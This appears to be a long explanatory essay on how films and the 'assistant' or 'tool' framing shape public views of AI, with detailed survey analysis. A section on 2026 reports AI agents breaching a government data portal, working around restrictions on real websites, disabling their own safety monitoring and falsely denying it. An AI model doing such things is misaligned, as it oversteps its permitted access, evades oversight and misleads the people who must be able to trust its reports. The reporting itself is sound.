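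The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) makes a related case about policy. It grew out of four workshops with more than 150 experts, and Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal were among its authors. It argues that most people know little about the technology and therefore rely on stories and their own experience, and that politicians then respond to the public's impressions or share them. False fears can lead to stifling rules or to time wasted on improbable dangers, and inflated hopes can lead governments to leave an industry alone when it needs rules. The report is a synthesis of discussions and does not measure whether films have affected laws.

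Their remedy is a wider range of stories. In *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the review, the Royal Society contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, the friendly robot cat of Japanese comics, and said that more diverse portrayals were needed to secure public confidence in AI. But confidence is a different goal from accuracy, since a more accurate picture of AI could make people trust it less.

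The best reply to Hermann is that a machine doesn't need a will of its own to act against its owner's wishes. Most of the harms Hermann worries about come from systems that serve whoever runs them, but the storage program described earlier, which deletes a company's backups to save money, harms the company itself. Someone who dismisses the Terminator and worries only about surveillance could overlook that kind of failure. American newspapers' attention to lost jobs and privacy also suggests that films have displaced other concerns less than critics fear.

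Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, goes further than Hermann and traces the idea of AI as an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) to literal readings of fiction. But an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Novelists, for example, described journeys to the Moon long before anyone went there. A separate argument is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find important causal claims in it unproven.

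### Fiction as false evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the same films for nearly the opposite reason. He has argued since the early 2000s that a superintelligence could kill everyone, and he thinks films make that danger harder to discuss seriously. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he writes that when he mentions advanced AI, more than half the time he hears, "Oh, you mean like the *Terminator* movies". *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, dates his first use of the fallacy's name to a 2003 talk.

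Yudkowsky mainly argues that writers choose events because they make a good story. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an ending may be more likely than a heroic victory over robots, but it would be dull to watch. Writers also have to commit to particular details where an honest forecaster would often say "I don't know". If a plot contains ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11 per cent.

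He also uses information theory to explain why it is a mistake to ask whether the future will be like *The Matrix*. Suppose a scenario is so specific that its odds start at about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so after 98 bits they are still only 1 to 4, but five more bits raise them to 8 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the scenario worth considering, and a person who starts with *The Matrix* is considering it without that evidence.

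Yudkowsky argues that people treat films about AI as if they were historical cases from a planet much like Earth. Somebody who hears about a very smart AI, for example, replies that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. In his words, "The movie is not believed, but it is available." The films also make the subject feel like entertainment and present it as a war between two sides, so people stop discussing how engineers might design a safe system or whether a fight would even take place.

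His logical argument is stronger than his psychological one. An invented event is no evidence of how often such events happen, whatever its effect on an audience. But the essay also relies on the claim that glimpsing a single word can strongly change people's probability estimates, and psychologists have since failed to reproduce many well-known priming results. Pachur's findings also suggest that people can discount examples from a poor source.

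The best defence of fiction is that a story can work as a thought experiment, showing step by step how an accident might unfold, though not how probable it is. People who warn about AI also use stories this way. A researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, but added that a danger that is easy to describe may not be the greatest one.

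### Stories as preparation

Other writers think science fiction helps people prepare for real dangers. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) quotes the novelist Chen Qiufan, who writes that speculative stories can warn readers and make them think deeply about technology. If people tend to dismiss dangers they cannot picture, a film may help by showing them one. It also gives millions of people the same example to discuss. Anyone who has seen *2001: A Space Odyssey* can quickly grasp why a machine might resist being switched off.

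In *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) looked in science fiction for more useful material than the killer robot. They interviewed technologists, science fiction writers and other experts, held a workshop, and led an analysis of almost 100 recent works. They treat fiction as a source of ideas for near-term policy, a more modest use than forecasting.

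A story can prepare people for the wrong danger. Viewers who learned about dangerous AI from *The Terminator* may watch for a metal skeleton with red eyes and relax around a polite system with no body. Apocalyptic stories may also reduce confidence in useful applications, as *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* acknowledges. How well fiction prepares people depends greatly on the story. Clarke's novel of *2001*, in which HAL kills because its orders conflict, is better preparation than a film about a machine that hates people.

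### Tools and agents

Critics of the assistant framing object instead that it hides how far AI systems can act for themselves. Researchers and critics were already having a version of this argument within a year of Siri's launch. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the organisation where Yudkowsky worked for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, leaving the driver free to ignore it. An agent would also drive the car. Karnofsky thought that even a very powerful AI could be a tool that calculates which action would best serve a purpose and explains the result to a person, who then decides.

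Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"* (2012) that requiring a user to approve an AI's advice protects people only if the user can judge that advice. A driver can easily see what is wrong with a bad route, but a plan to cure a disease or reorganise an economy might have consequences that no user could foresee, and the user would approve it anyway.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen added an economic argument that companies will prefer agents even if tools are safer, because agents are faster and more useful. If a program takes a second to make a decision and a person takes a minute to approve it, a competitor that removes the approval step can make about sixty times as many decisions. Gwern also argued that agents learn better because they can choose what to try next and which data to collect.

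Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, defended a more elaborate version of the tool in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded job with limited time and resources. One service might design a part, another test it, and a third look for dangers. Together they could do anything a superintelligence could, including improve AI, without any single system pursuing its own long-term goal. Drexler answers arguments like Gwern's by saying that customers want results, and that a system can deliver them through many steps without having any goal beyond the task.

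The market has since moved in the direction Gwern predicted, as Dots and Muse show. Drexler was also partly right, since most commercial agents work on bounded tasks that a person has set. Karnofsky came to take the danger of agents seriously, and in 2022 published the essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*.

The word "assistant" also doesn't convey how quickly the systems improve. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, measured the length of software tasks by how long skilled people took to complete them, then gave the same tasks to AI models. The length of task that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold in three and a half years.

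### What agents did in 2026

Until recently, people who worried about agents had to rely mostly on thought experiments and laboratory tests. In 2026 AI companies began to publish cases from their own systems. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

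On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring software, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might merely have been too persistent in a harmless way, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

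Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had run into a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. In July a small version of the model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

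These reports support the criticism of the assistant framing, since a user who pictures an assistant as a better search box would not expect it to bypass a restriction or switch off a monitor. They don't support the idea of a conscious, hostile machine, because an agent that is too persistent in finishing a task could do all of this without feelings or malice. They also can't show how common such behaviour is, because the companies chose which cases to publish, and calculating a rate would require the total number of tasks their agents attempted.

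### The case for calling AI a tool

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the fullest defence of the tool framing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that doing so requires neither drastic laws nor a scientific breakthrough. They do not consider AI trivial, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

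Much of their argument is about speed. A laboratory may invent a method in a month, but companies then have to build products with it, and other organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. The essay is similarly cautious about figures on AI use. About 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

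Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control through ordinary engineering and management. An organisation can monitor and audit a system, restrict its access and install automatic cut-offs. Much of the protection has to come from outside the AI model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a shop or a fraudster, so email filters remain necessary however well the model behaves. They also expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work.

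Calling AI a tool also makes it harder for a company to blame its product. If a hospital's software gives bad advice, the word "tool" directs attention to whoever built it, bought it and failed to test it. Hermann makes the same point about sociotechnical blindness, and Dihal and Duarte make it about pictures of robots. However, responsibility doesn't depend on the word "tool". The law can hold owners liable when their dogs bite, even though dogs aren't tools. Similarly, a company can be responsible for an agent because the agent may do something that nobody ordered.

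Critics also dispute the predicted pace of adoption. The writer Scott Alexander, working with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people had started using AI at work without waiting for their institutions to adapt. The rapid growth of Meta's Muse supports Alexander, although opening an account takes far less effort than reorganising a factory to use AI.

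Both sides can cite the incidents of 2026. Anthropic responded by cutting off internet access, the kind of ordinary control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But the OpenAI agents weakened the monitoring itself, which Narayanan and Kapoor count on to keep people in charge. If that happened only because the agents had permissions they didn't need, the solution is to remove those permissions. But the tool framing will become inaccurate if more capable agents regularly find ways around well-designed limits.

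Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, defends the helper picture for another reason. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he warns about "seemingly conscious AI", which shows all the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it feels anything. He thinks developers could build it within two or three years by combining fluent language, a warm personality, long memory, claims about feelings and the ability to set goals. He sees no evidence that today's systems are conscious, but he fears that many people will believe they are, grow attached to them and campaign for AI rights or even citizenship. He therefore wants companies to leave out features that suggest consciousness and to present AI only as AI.

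Suleyman's proposal is difficult to carry out because some of those features also make an assistant useful. People want a helper that remembers them, speaks naturally and can carry out a plan. A more serious objection is that nobody knows for certain which systems could feel. If one did, a rule against showing signs of feeling would hide the evidence. The proposal also does little about unintended actions, since an agent that never mentions feelings can still work around a restriction.

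### Disagreements about facts and about emphasis

Hermann and Yudkowsky agree that films are bad evidence about AI, but Hermann wants people to think more about surveillance and discrimination, and Yudkowsky about superintelligence. Much of this is a difference of emphasis, because both kinds of danger could be real. But it rests on a factual disagreement about whether machines could ever escape human control, which surveys of the public cannot settle. Surveys and experiments can test their shared claim that films change how people think about real AI.

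Gwern and the defenders of tool AI disagree mostly about facts, namely whether competition leads companies to remove human approval and whether limits on access still work as agents become more capable. Competition has already led companies to remove human approval to some extent. Whether access limits will keep working is an open question, and data on how many times agents break them per thousand tasks would help answer it more than further individual cases.

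Part of the dispute over "normal technology" is about what the phrase means. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to describe present AI, to predict its future and to recommend how people should treat it. An agent that disables its monitor is evidence against the description, and perhaps against the prediction. The recommendation that people should stay in control could still be right, and such an incident may make it more urgent.

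## What the public thinks AI is and what it fears

Surveys can show whether people think of AI as a sentient machine or as an assistant. Researchers have asked people to describe AI in their own words, to say whether they think it can feel, and to choose between policies. Most of these surveys cover only the United States, and several predate the AI agents of 2026.

### What people compare AI to

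Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". They recruited about 1,000 people a month between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Technical problems cost them four of those months. They disabled copying and pasting and discarded 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, which left 11,790. Software grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 types. Ten of them are:

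| Type | Share of answers | Typical comparison | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | A calculator or a Swiss Army knife | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | An extra brain that helps solve problems | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Google, but with a direct answer | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | An employee who gets most tasks right | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | A machine that tries to think | Rose |
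| Computer | 7% | A powerful computer or program | Fell |
| Teacher | 3% | A professor or a coach | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | A friend who knows a great deal | Rose |
| God | 1% | A being that knows everything | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | Someone who passes off others' work as their own | No clear change |

Assistants and robots were equally common comparisons, together making up only about a sixth of the answers. People who compared AI to a robot did not necessarily think it was sentient. One chose a robot because it processes information but has no feelings, while another mentioned the Terminator.

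The researchers used a language model to score how human-like each answer was. The model replaces "AI" with a pronoun, and the score compares the probability of "he" or "she" with the probability of "it":

human-likeness = log [P(he or she) / P(it)]

A score above zero means a human pronoun is more likely. For example, "He is a teacher" is much more probable than "It is a teacher", so the answer "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like. "AI is a calculator" should not count, because hardly anyone calls a calculator "he".

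Human-likeness rose by 34 per cent over the period. The score depends on the noun a person chose, and words for jobs, such as "assistant", usually go with a human pronoun. Someone who calls AI an assistant may have picked up the word from the companies that sell it, so the rise doesn't show that a third more people thought AI had a mind.

Cheng and colleagues measured warmth and competence by comparing each answer with a list of 6,180 words that earlier research had linked to high or low levels of these qualities. Warmth rose by 41 per cent and competence fell by 8 per cent. The rise in warmth is hard to interpret because the scale runs from −1 to 1, and a small change can be a large percentage change if the average starts close to zero. The method also misjudges some answers. It rated "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm, and a comparison to a friend who can't get up and leave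 as cold. Averaging about a thousand answers a month should cancel out many such errors, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its size.

Perceived competence fell even though AI models improved quickly over the same period, perhaps because people had by then used chatbots enough to notice their mistakes. The researchers did not test this explanation, though one participant compared AI to a personal assistant who is useful but makes errors.

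People whose metaphors for AI suggested more warmth or competence trusted it more. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI tools and the month of the survey explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. The types of metaphor explained another 3 per cent, and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness a further 6. Warmth and competence predicted trust about as well as use of AI tools did, and human-likeness predicted it more weakly. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, even though a thief is human, while those who compared it to a god or a brain trusted it more.

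These links don't show that the metaphor caused the trust, because each person answered only once, and someone who already trusts AI may choose a friendlier comparison. Participants also gave their metaphor just before answering questions about trust, which may have influenced those answers. The researchers did not ask about regulation, so their study covers only the early steps from portrayal to policy preference.

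### Whether people think AI can feel

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation in New York, has surveyed American adults about AI since 2021 in a series called AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience). *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the early results. The institute put the same questions to 1,232 people in late 2021 and 1,169 others in spring 2023, and supplementary questions to another 1,099 between May and July 2023.

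In the main 2023 survey, 19 per cent of respondents said that some existing robots or AIs were sentient, 42 per cent said that none were, and 39 per cent were not sure. Asked separately how many years it would take for AI to become sentient, 20 per cent said it already was. The share who said that some existing robots or AIs were sentient had not changed significantly since 2021. Between the two surveys, a Google engineer had publicly claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

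Respondents on the whole distinguished between intelligence and sentience, crediting AI with thought much more readily than with feeling. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating in 2023 was 67 for analytical thinking and about 37 for having feelings. These ratings had risen since 2021 by about four and three points, respectively.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the next wave, from November and December 2024. In its nationally representative sample of 1,099 people, 17 per cent thought sentient AI already existed, 45 per cent did not and 38 per cent were not sure. The drop from 19 per cent is within the margin of error. The metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected became more human-like over much of the same period, so people may have begun to talk about AI more as they would about a person without becoming more likely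 to think it could feel. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions that the institute ran another wave in 2025 but gives no results from it.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The typical member of the public gave a 5 per cent chance that an AI with subjective experience already existed, a 30 per cent chance that one would exist by 2034 and a 60 per cent chance by 2100. The AI researchers gave similar estimates, slightly lower for 2024 and slightly higher for 2100.

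The public's median estimate was 5 per cent, but the average was 16 per cent because a minority gave much higher figures. This fits the AIMS results fairly well. Most people think today's AI probably can't feel, and perhaps one in six thinks it already does.

The public and AI researchers differed more about what AI could do without subjective experience. Most of the public thought a system would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list that most AI researchers thought required it. The public's view could affect how people respond to AI products. Someone who thinks only a machine with feelings could be a good therapist, for example, may conclude that a chatbot that gives good advice has feelings.

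The public was also more likely than AI researchers to agree that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. Among the public, 59 per cent agreed and 14 per cent disagreed, compared with 46 per cent and 25 per cent of researchers. Many people therefore associate sentience with danger, as films do, although their answers don't show where they got the idea.

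### How the wording changes the answers

Support for a ban on sentient AI varies greatly between surveys. In the main AIMS series, support was 58 per cent in 2021, 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024. In the supplementary 2023 survey, 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI and 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. But in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 31 per cent of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41 per cent disagreed.

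Part of the gap comes from how the researchers calculated the percentages. AIMS leaves out people who chose "no opinion". If the other survey left out everyone who neither agreed nor disagreed, its 31 per cent would become about 43 per cent, still far below 66 per cent. The terms also differed. AIMS used "sentience", defined using happiness and suffering as examples, while the other survey used "subjective experience", which also covers perception. Respondents to the other survey also judged the ban alongside other policies, such as regulation, which 66 per cent of the public wanted immediately, and people who can choose a milder measure may feel less need to support a ban.

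Forecasts differ just as much. The typical AIMS respondent in 2023 guessed that sentient AI would arrive within five years, excluding those who thought it never would. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked some respondents for the year by which AI with subjective experience would be 50 per cent likely, and the typical answer was 2050. People's guesses about an unfamiliar technology seem to depend heavily on how they are asked.

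The AIMS researchers tested some effects of wording. 56 per cent of respondents agreed that robots and AIs deserve respect, but 71 per cent agreed when the statement specified sentient ones. The average rating for having feelings was about five points lower when the question asked about "large language models" instead of "robots/AIs". The definition of robots and AIs that respondents read may help to explain this, because it covered computer programs, robots and virtual copies of human brains "that may exist now or in the future". A person who reads that may well think of a film character before answering a question about today's AI.

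Some changes of wording made little difference. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in some AI development. When AIMS presented the arguments for the pause, 69 per cent of respondents supported it. Support was still 66 per cent when the question was written from the critics' point of view.

People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. In the supplementary AIMS survey, 48 per cent agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and 57 per cent agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI, so some people probably agreed with both. Majorities also supported bans on human-robot hybrids (72 per cent) and on humans enhanced with AI (71 per cent). Support for a ban on sentient AI was slightly lower, and may partly reflect a general dislike of strange new technologies.

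### Who answers the questions

Many psychologists recruit participants through Prolific because it is fast and fairly cheap. In late 2024 Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questions to 1,510 Americans on Prolific and to their usual sample, recruited by the polling company Ipsos and other panels. They used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity, but the two samples' answers still differed significantly on 82 per cent of the questions.

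| | Ipsos sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Think sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Think it does not | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Think sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |
| Support a ban on sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |

People recruited through Prolific had more experience with AI and were more educated, more liberal and less religious. They also saw less risk in AI and felt less moral concern for it. Giving more weight to underrepresented groups can often correct an unbalanced sample, but it would not have worked here because the characteristics the researchers examined explained only about 4 per cent of the gap in moral concern. Those characteristics also predicted that Prolific users would perceive slightly more threat from AI, when in fact they perceived less.

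The comparison does not prove that the Ipsos figures are right, because Ipsos also polled people who had signed up to answer surveys, which is less reliable than inviting people at random. But the Ipsos sample matched the population on more characteristics, including education, and relatively few of its members had talked to an AI.

The metaphor study may have the same problem, because Cheng and colleagues also recruited through Prolific. They call their sample nationally representative because it matched the population on gender, ethnicity, education and age, but the AIMS comparison shows that a sample can match on several such characteristics and still see less risk in AI than other Americans do. The real shares for "robot" or "thief" could therefore be higher than 8 and 0.5 per cent. The trends are more reliable because the researchers used the same source every month, though its users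 may have changed over time.

### What Americans worried about in 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults in September 2026, using a panel that NORC recruits by random selection. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 per cent too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said it was too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 49 per cent had said "too fast", but 19 per cent had been unsure, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

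The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans almost every year, in similar wording, whether they feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Park (2026) reports that 37 per cent were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. The share jumped to 52 per cent in 2023 and was still 52 per cent in June 2026, when only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

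The jump came in the first year after ChatGPT's release, as AI assistants were becoming familiar. Concern hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, while people's metaphors for AI were becoming warmer. At least nationally, concern did not fall as people came to see AI as more of a friend or an assistant. The two measures may reflect different attitudes, since a person can find a chatbot pleasant and still worry about what AI will do to their job.

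Two thirds of Americans also wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, while 12 per cent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025, and stood at 74 per cent among Democrats and 61 per cent among Republicans. Navigator Research also publishes advice on political messages, so its results deserve a little more caution than those of Pew or NORC, but they are broadly consistent with them.

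It is harder to say which harms people fear most. In the September poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Around half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. These are priorities for the government, which are a little different from fears. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

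"Human control" can also mean several things. Some respondents may have been thinking of preventing an AI from escaping its makers, and others of having a doctor check a diagnosis. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found strong demand for the second kind of control. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, people were generally open to letting AI do various medical and administrative tasks, but they largely wanted a person to review its work. They also had worries that, like the wish for review, do not depend on AI being conscious. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and about half thought AI would make patients' health information less secure.

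A single ranking of harms can mislead, because the order can depend on whether people rank them by likelihood or by damage. In an older survey, reported in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered voters to rate 18 possible harms on each measure. Voters thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic harm or loss of privacy, but much more damaging if they happened.

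The researchers also surveyed 120 AI experts, who ranked the risks in a broadly similar order. Voters rated AI risks as more likely and more damaging overall than the experts did, and the gap was especially large for deliberate misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons. Voters also tended to link cyberattacks and the spread of false information with economic damage, so for many of them, worries about misinformation and about their livelihoods may be connected.

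### Whether support for regulation depends on fear of sentient machines

Most support for AI regulation does not appear to come from a belief that today's systems are conscious. Only about 17 per cent thought they were in 2024, while 66 per cent wanted more regulation in 2026. Even if everyone who held that belief wanted more regulation, they would make up only about a quarter of its supporters. The two figures come from different surveys, but the gap is large. People might, however, want rules now because they expect sentient AI later.

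Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the supplementary 2023 AIMS survey to test what predicts support for slowing AI development and for a set of bans on sentient AI, AI smarter than humans, and data centres big enough to train such AI. Age, gender, income, politics and similar characteristics explained only 6 to 8 per cent of the variation in support. Adding trust and perceived risk raised this to 46 per cent.

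Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for slowing development and for bans. People whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher tended to be about 0.5 standard deviations more supportive of slowing development and about 0.6 more supportive of bans. People who trusted AI systems more were less supportive of both.

Trust in government by itself had almost no correlation with support for either policy. It predicted slightly more support only after the researchers accounted for trust in companies and in AI itself. Some people who trust the government also trust companies, and trust in companies is associated with less support.

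Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk by averaging agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. A person who fears Skynet and a person who fears unemployment could both score high, so the average can't show which kind of AI people feared. Still, respondents agreed least with the statement about extinction, which averaged 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and most with the one about future generations, which averaged 5.1.

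Support averaged 4.82 out of 7 for a ban on sentient AI and 4.66 for a ban on AI smarter than humans. That 0.16-point difference is small compared with the spread of about 1.9 points, giving an effect size of about 0.08. People who supported one ban also tended to support the others. In this survey, sentience therefore added very little to people's objections to advanced AI.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, offer stronger evidence that people want safety rules even when nobody mentions conscious machines. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, each of which combined three features at random, such as whether it put safety or innovation first. Because the combinations were random, the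 researchers could measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that put innovation first. This preference was about four times as strong as the preference for government over company control, or for international over national rules. The preference for safety appeared in every country, although in China it was too small to rule out chance.

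The researchers described the benefits and risks of AI in workplaces, policing and warfare before asking people about each use. People preferred safety about equally in all three. The risks of lost jobs, surveillance and weaker human control over weapons were apparently enough to make them favour safety. But the results don't rule out that films also influenced people in the background, especially in how they imagine AI in war.

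Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, as were people who saw it as risky. The link with knowledge also suggests that support does not come mainly from mistaking film robots for real systems, since one would then expect better-informed people to be less supportive. Neither political ideology nor trust in government made a clear difference, and the effect of trust was also small in the American study.

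To separate the explanations, researchers would have to measure fear of sentient machines, job losses, surveillance, misinformation and loss of control in the same people, then check which fears still predicted support for regulation after accounting for the others. Neither study did this. Based on the available results, fear of sentient machines is probably not the main reason for the public's support, but it could still matter to some people and for some policies, especially a ban on sentient AI.

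The surveys also give little support to the idea that people who see AI as a helper think it needs no rules. Navigator Research found that most people want more regulation, even among the heaviest users of AI and those who like it most. In the 2023 data that Bullock and colleagues analysed, people who used AI and read about it more were somewhat less keen to slow its development, but no less likely to support bans.

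## Whether people who watch science fiction see AI differently

To find out whether films are linked to public views of AI, researchers have compared people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) provides the most informative comparison because it used a panel survey. NORC surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and surveyed 1,205 of them again about six months later.

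### What came to mind in 2020

Respondents began by writing the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Forty-eight per cent made a general comment about science or technology, and 554 people, more than a quarter of the sample, mentioned robots. Thirteen per cent gave answers that fitted the Pandora's box frame, such as machines taking over, and 9 per cent gave answers that fitted the social progress frame. Science fiction came up in 11 per cent of answers, and specific products or uses of AI came up in 9 per cent.

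Alexa had 45 mentions and Siri 30, compared with 35 for *The Terminator* or Skynet and ten for HAL or *2001*. So more than two years before ChatGPT, fictional machines and household assistants were about equally prominent in people's minds, and most people named neither. The survey had only one text box, and many people wrote a single word, which could be ambiguous. Someone who wrote "robot" could have been thinking of a film, a factory or a vacuum cleaner.

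Brewer and colleagues also coded 114 news stories about AI from the same months. Social progress appeared in 55 per cent of them and Pandora's box in 33 per cent. Pandora's box was the more common of the two in the public's answers, so people were not simply repeating the news. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely than others to mention a film or programme, but no more likely to describe AI as a catastrophe or as progress. People who mentioned fiction supported AI about as much as people who didn't. This is consistent with films mainly giving people with different opinions something to refer to.

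### Viewing, news and conversation

Both interviews measured support for AI with questions about developing it, publicly funding research on it, and banning it. The researchers reversed the answers to the question about a ban, then averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4. This score therefore measures general support for AI but not support for safety rules milder than a ban.

Respondents also reported how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked with others about new technology. Each question had four possible answers, which can be scored from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). Brewer and colleagues used these habits to predict support in the second interview, controlling for support in the first, age, education, party, total television viewing and other characteristics. A habit that still predicts support in the second interview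 after these controls is linked to a change of opinion between the two interviews.

Science fiction viewing on its own predicted almost no change in support. Each step up the viewing scale was associated with 0.02 points more support, which adds up to 0.06 points between the lightest and heaviest viewers. Given the margin of error, the true difference is probably between -0.12 and +0.24 points. A large overall effect over those months is therefore unlikely, but a small one in either direction is possible. By comparison, people who followed technology news nearly every day ended up 0.30 points more supportive than people who rarely did.

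Viewing did predict change in combination with the other two habits. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the link between one thing and another depends on a third. The researchers' model predicts these levels of support in the second interview:

| | Rarely or never watches science fiction | Watches nearly every day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely or never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 | +0.07 |
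| Follows it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 | +0.59 |
| Rarely or never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 | +0.06 |
| Talks about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 | −0.71 |

Among people who closely followed technology news, fans of science fiction were over half a point more supportive of AI than people who didn't watch the genre. Among people who often talked about technology, the fans were about 0.7 points less supportive. People who did neither had similar opinions of AI whether or not they watched science fiction.

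These differences describe unusual people. The gap of 0.59 points, for instance, applies to someone who follows technology news nearly every day but hardly ever talks about technology. The published coefficients make it possible to work out the link for other combinations:

change in support per step of viewing = 0.02 + 0.06 × news − 0.09 × talk

The average respondent scored 1.60 for news and 1.15 for talk, which gives about 0.01 per step of science fiction viewing. The two interactions therefore almost cancel for typical people, which is why viewing seemed not to matter on its own. For someone with the top score on both habits, the result is −0.07 per step, so a fan in this group would be about 0.2 points less supportive than someone who avoided science fiction.

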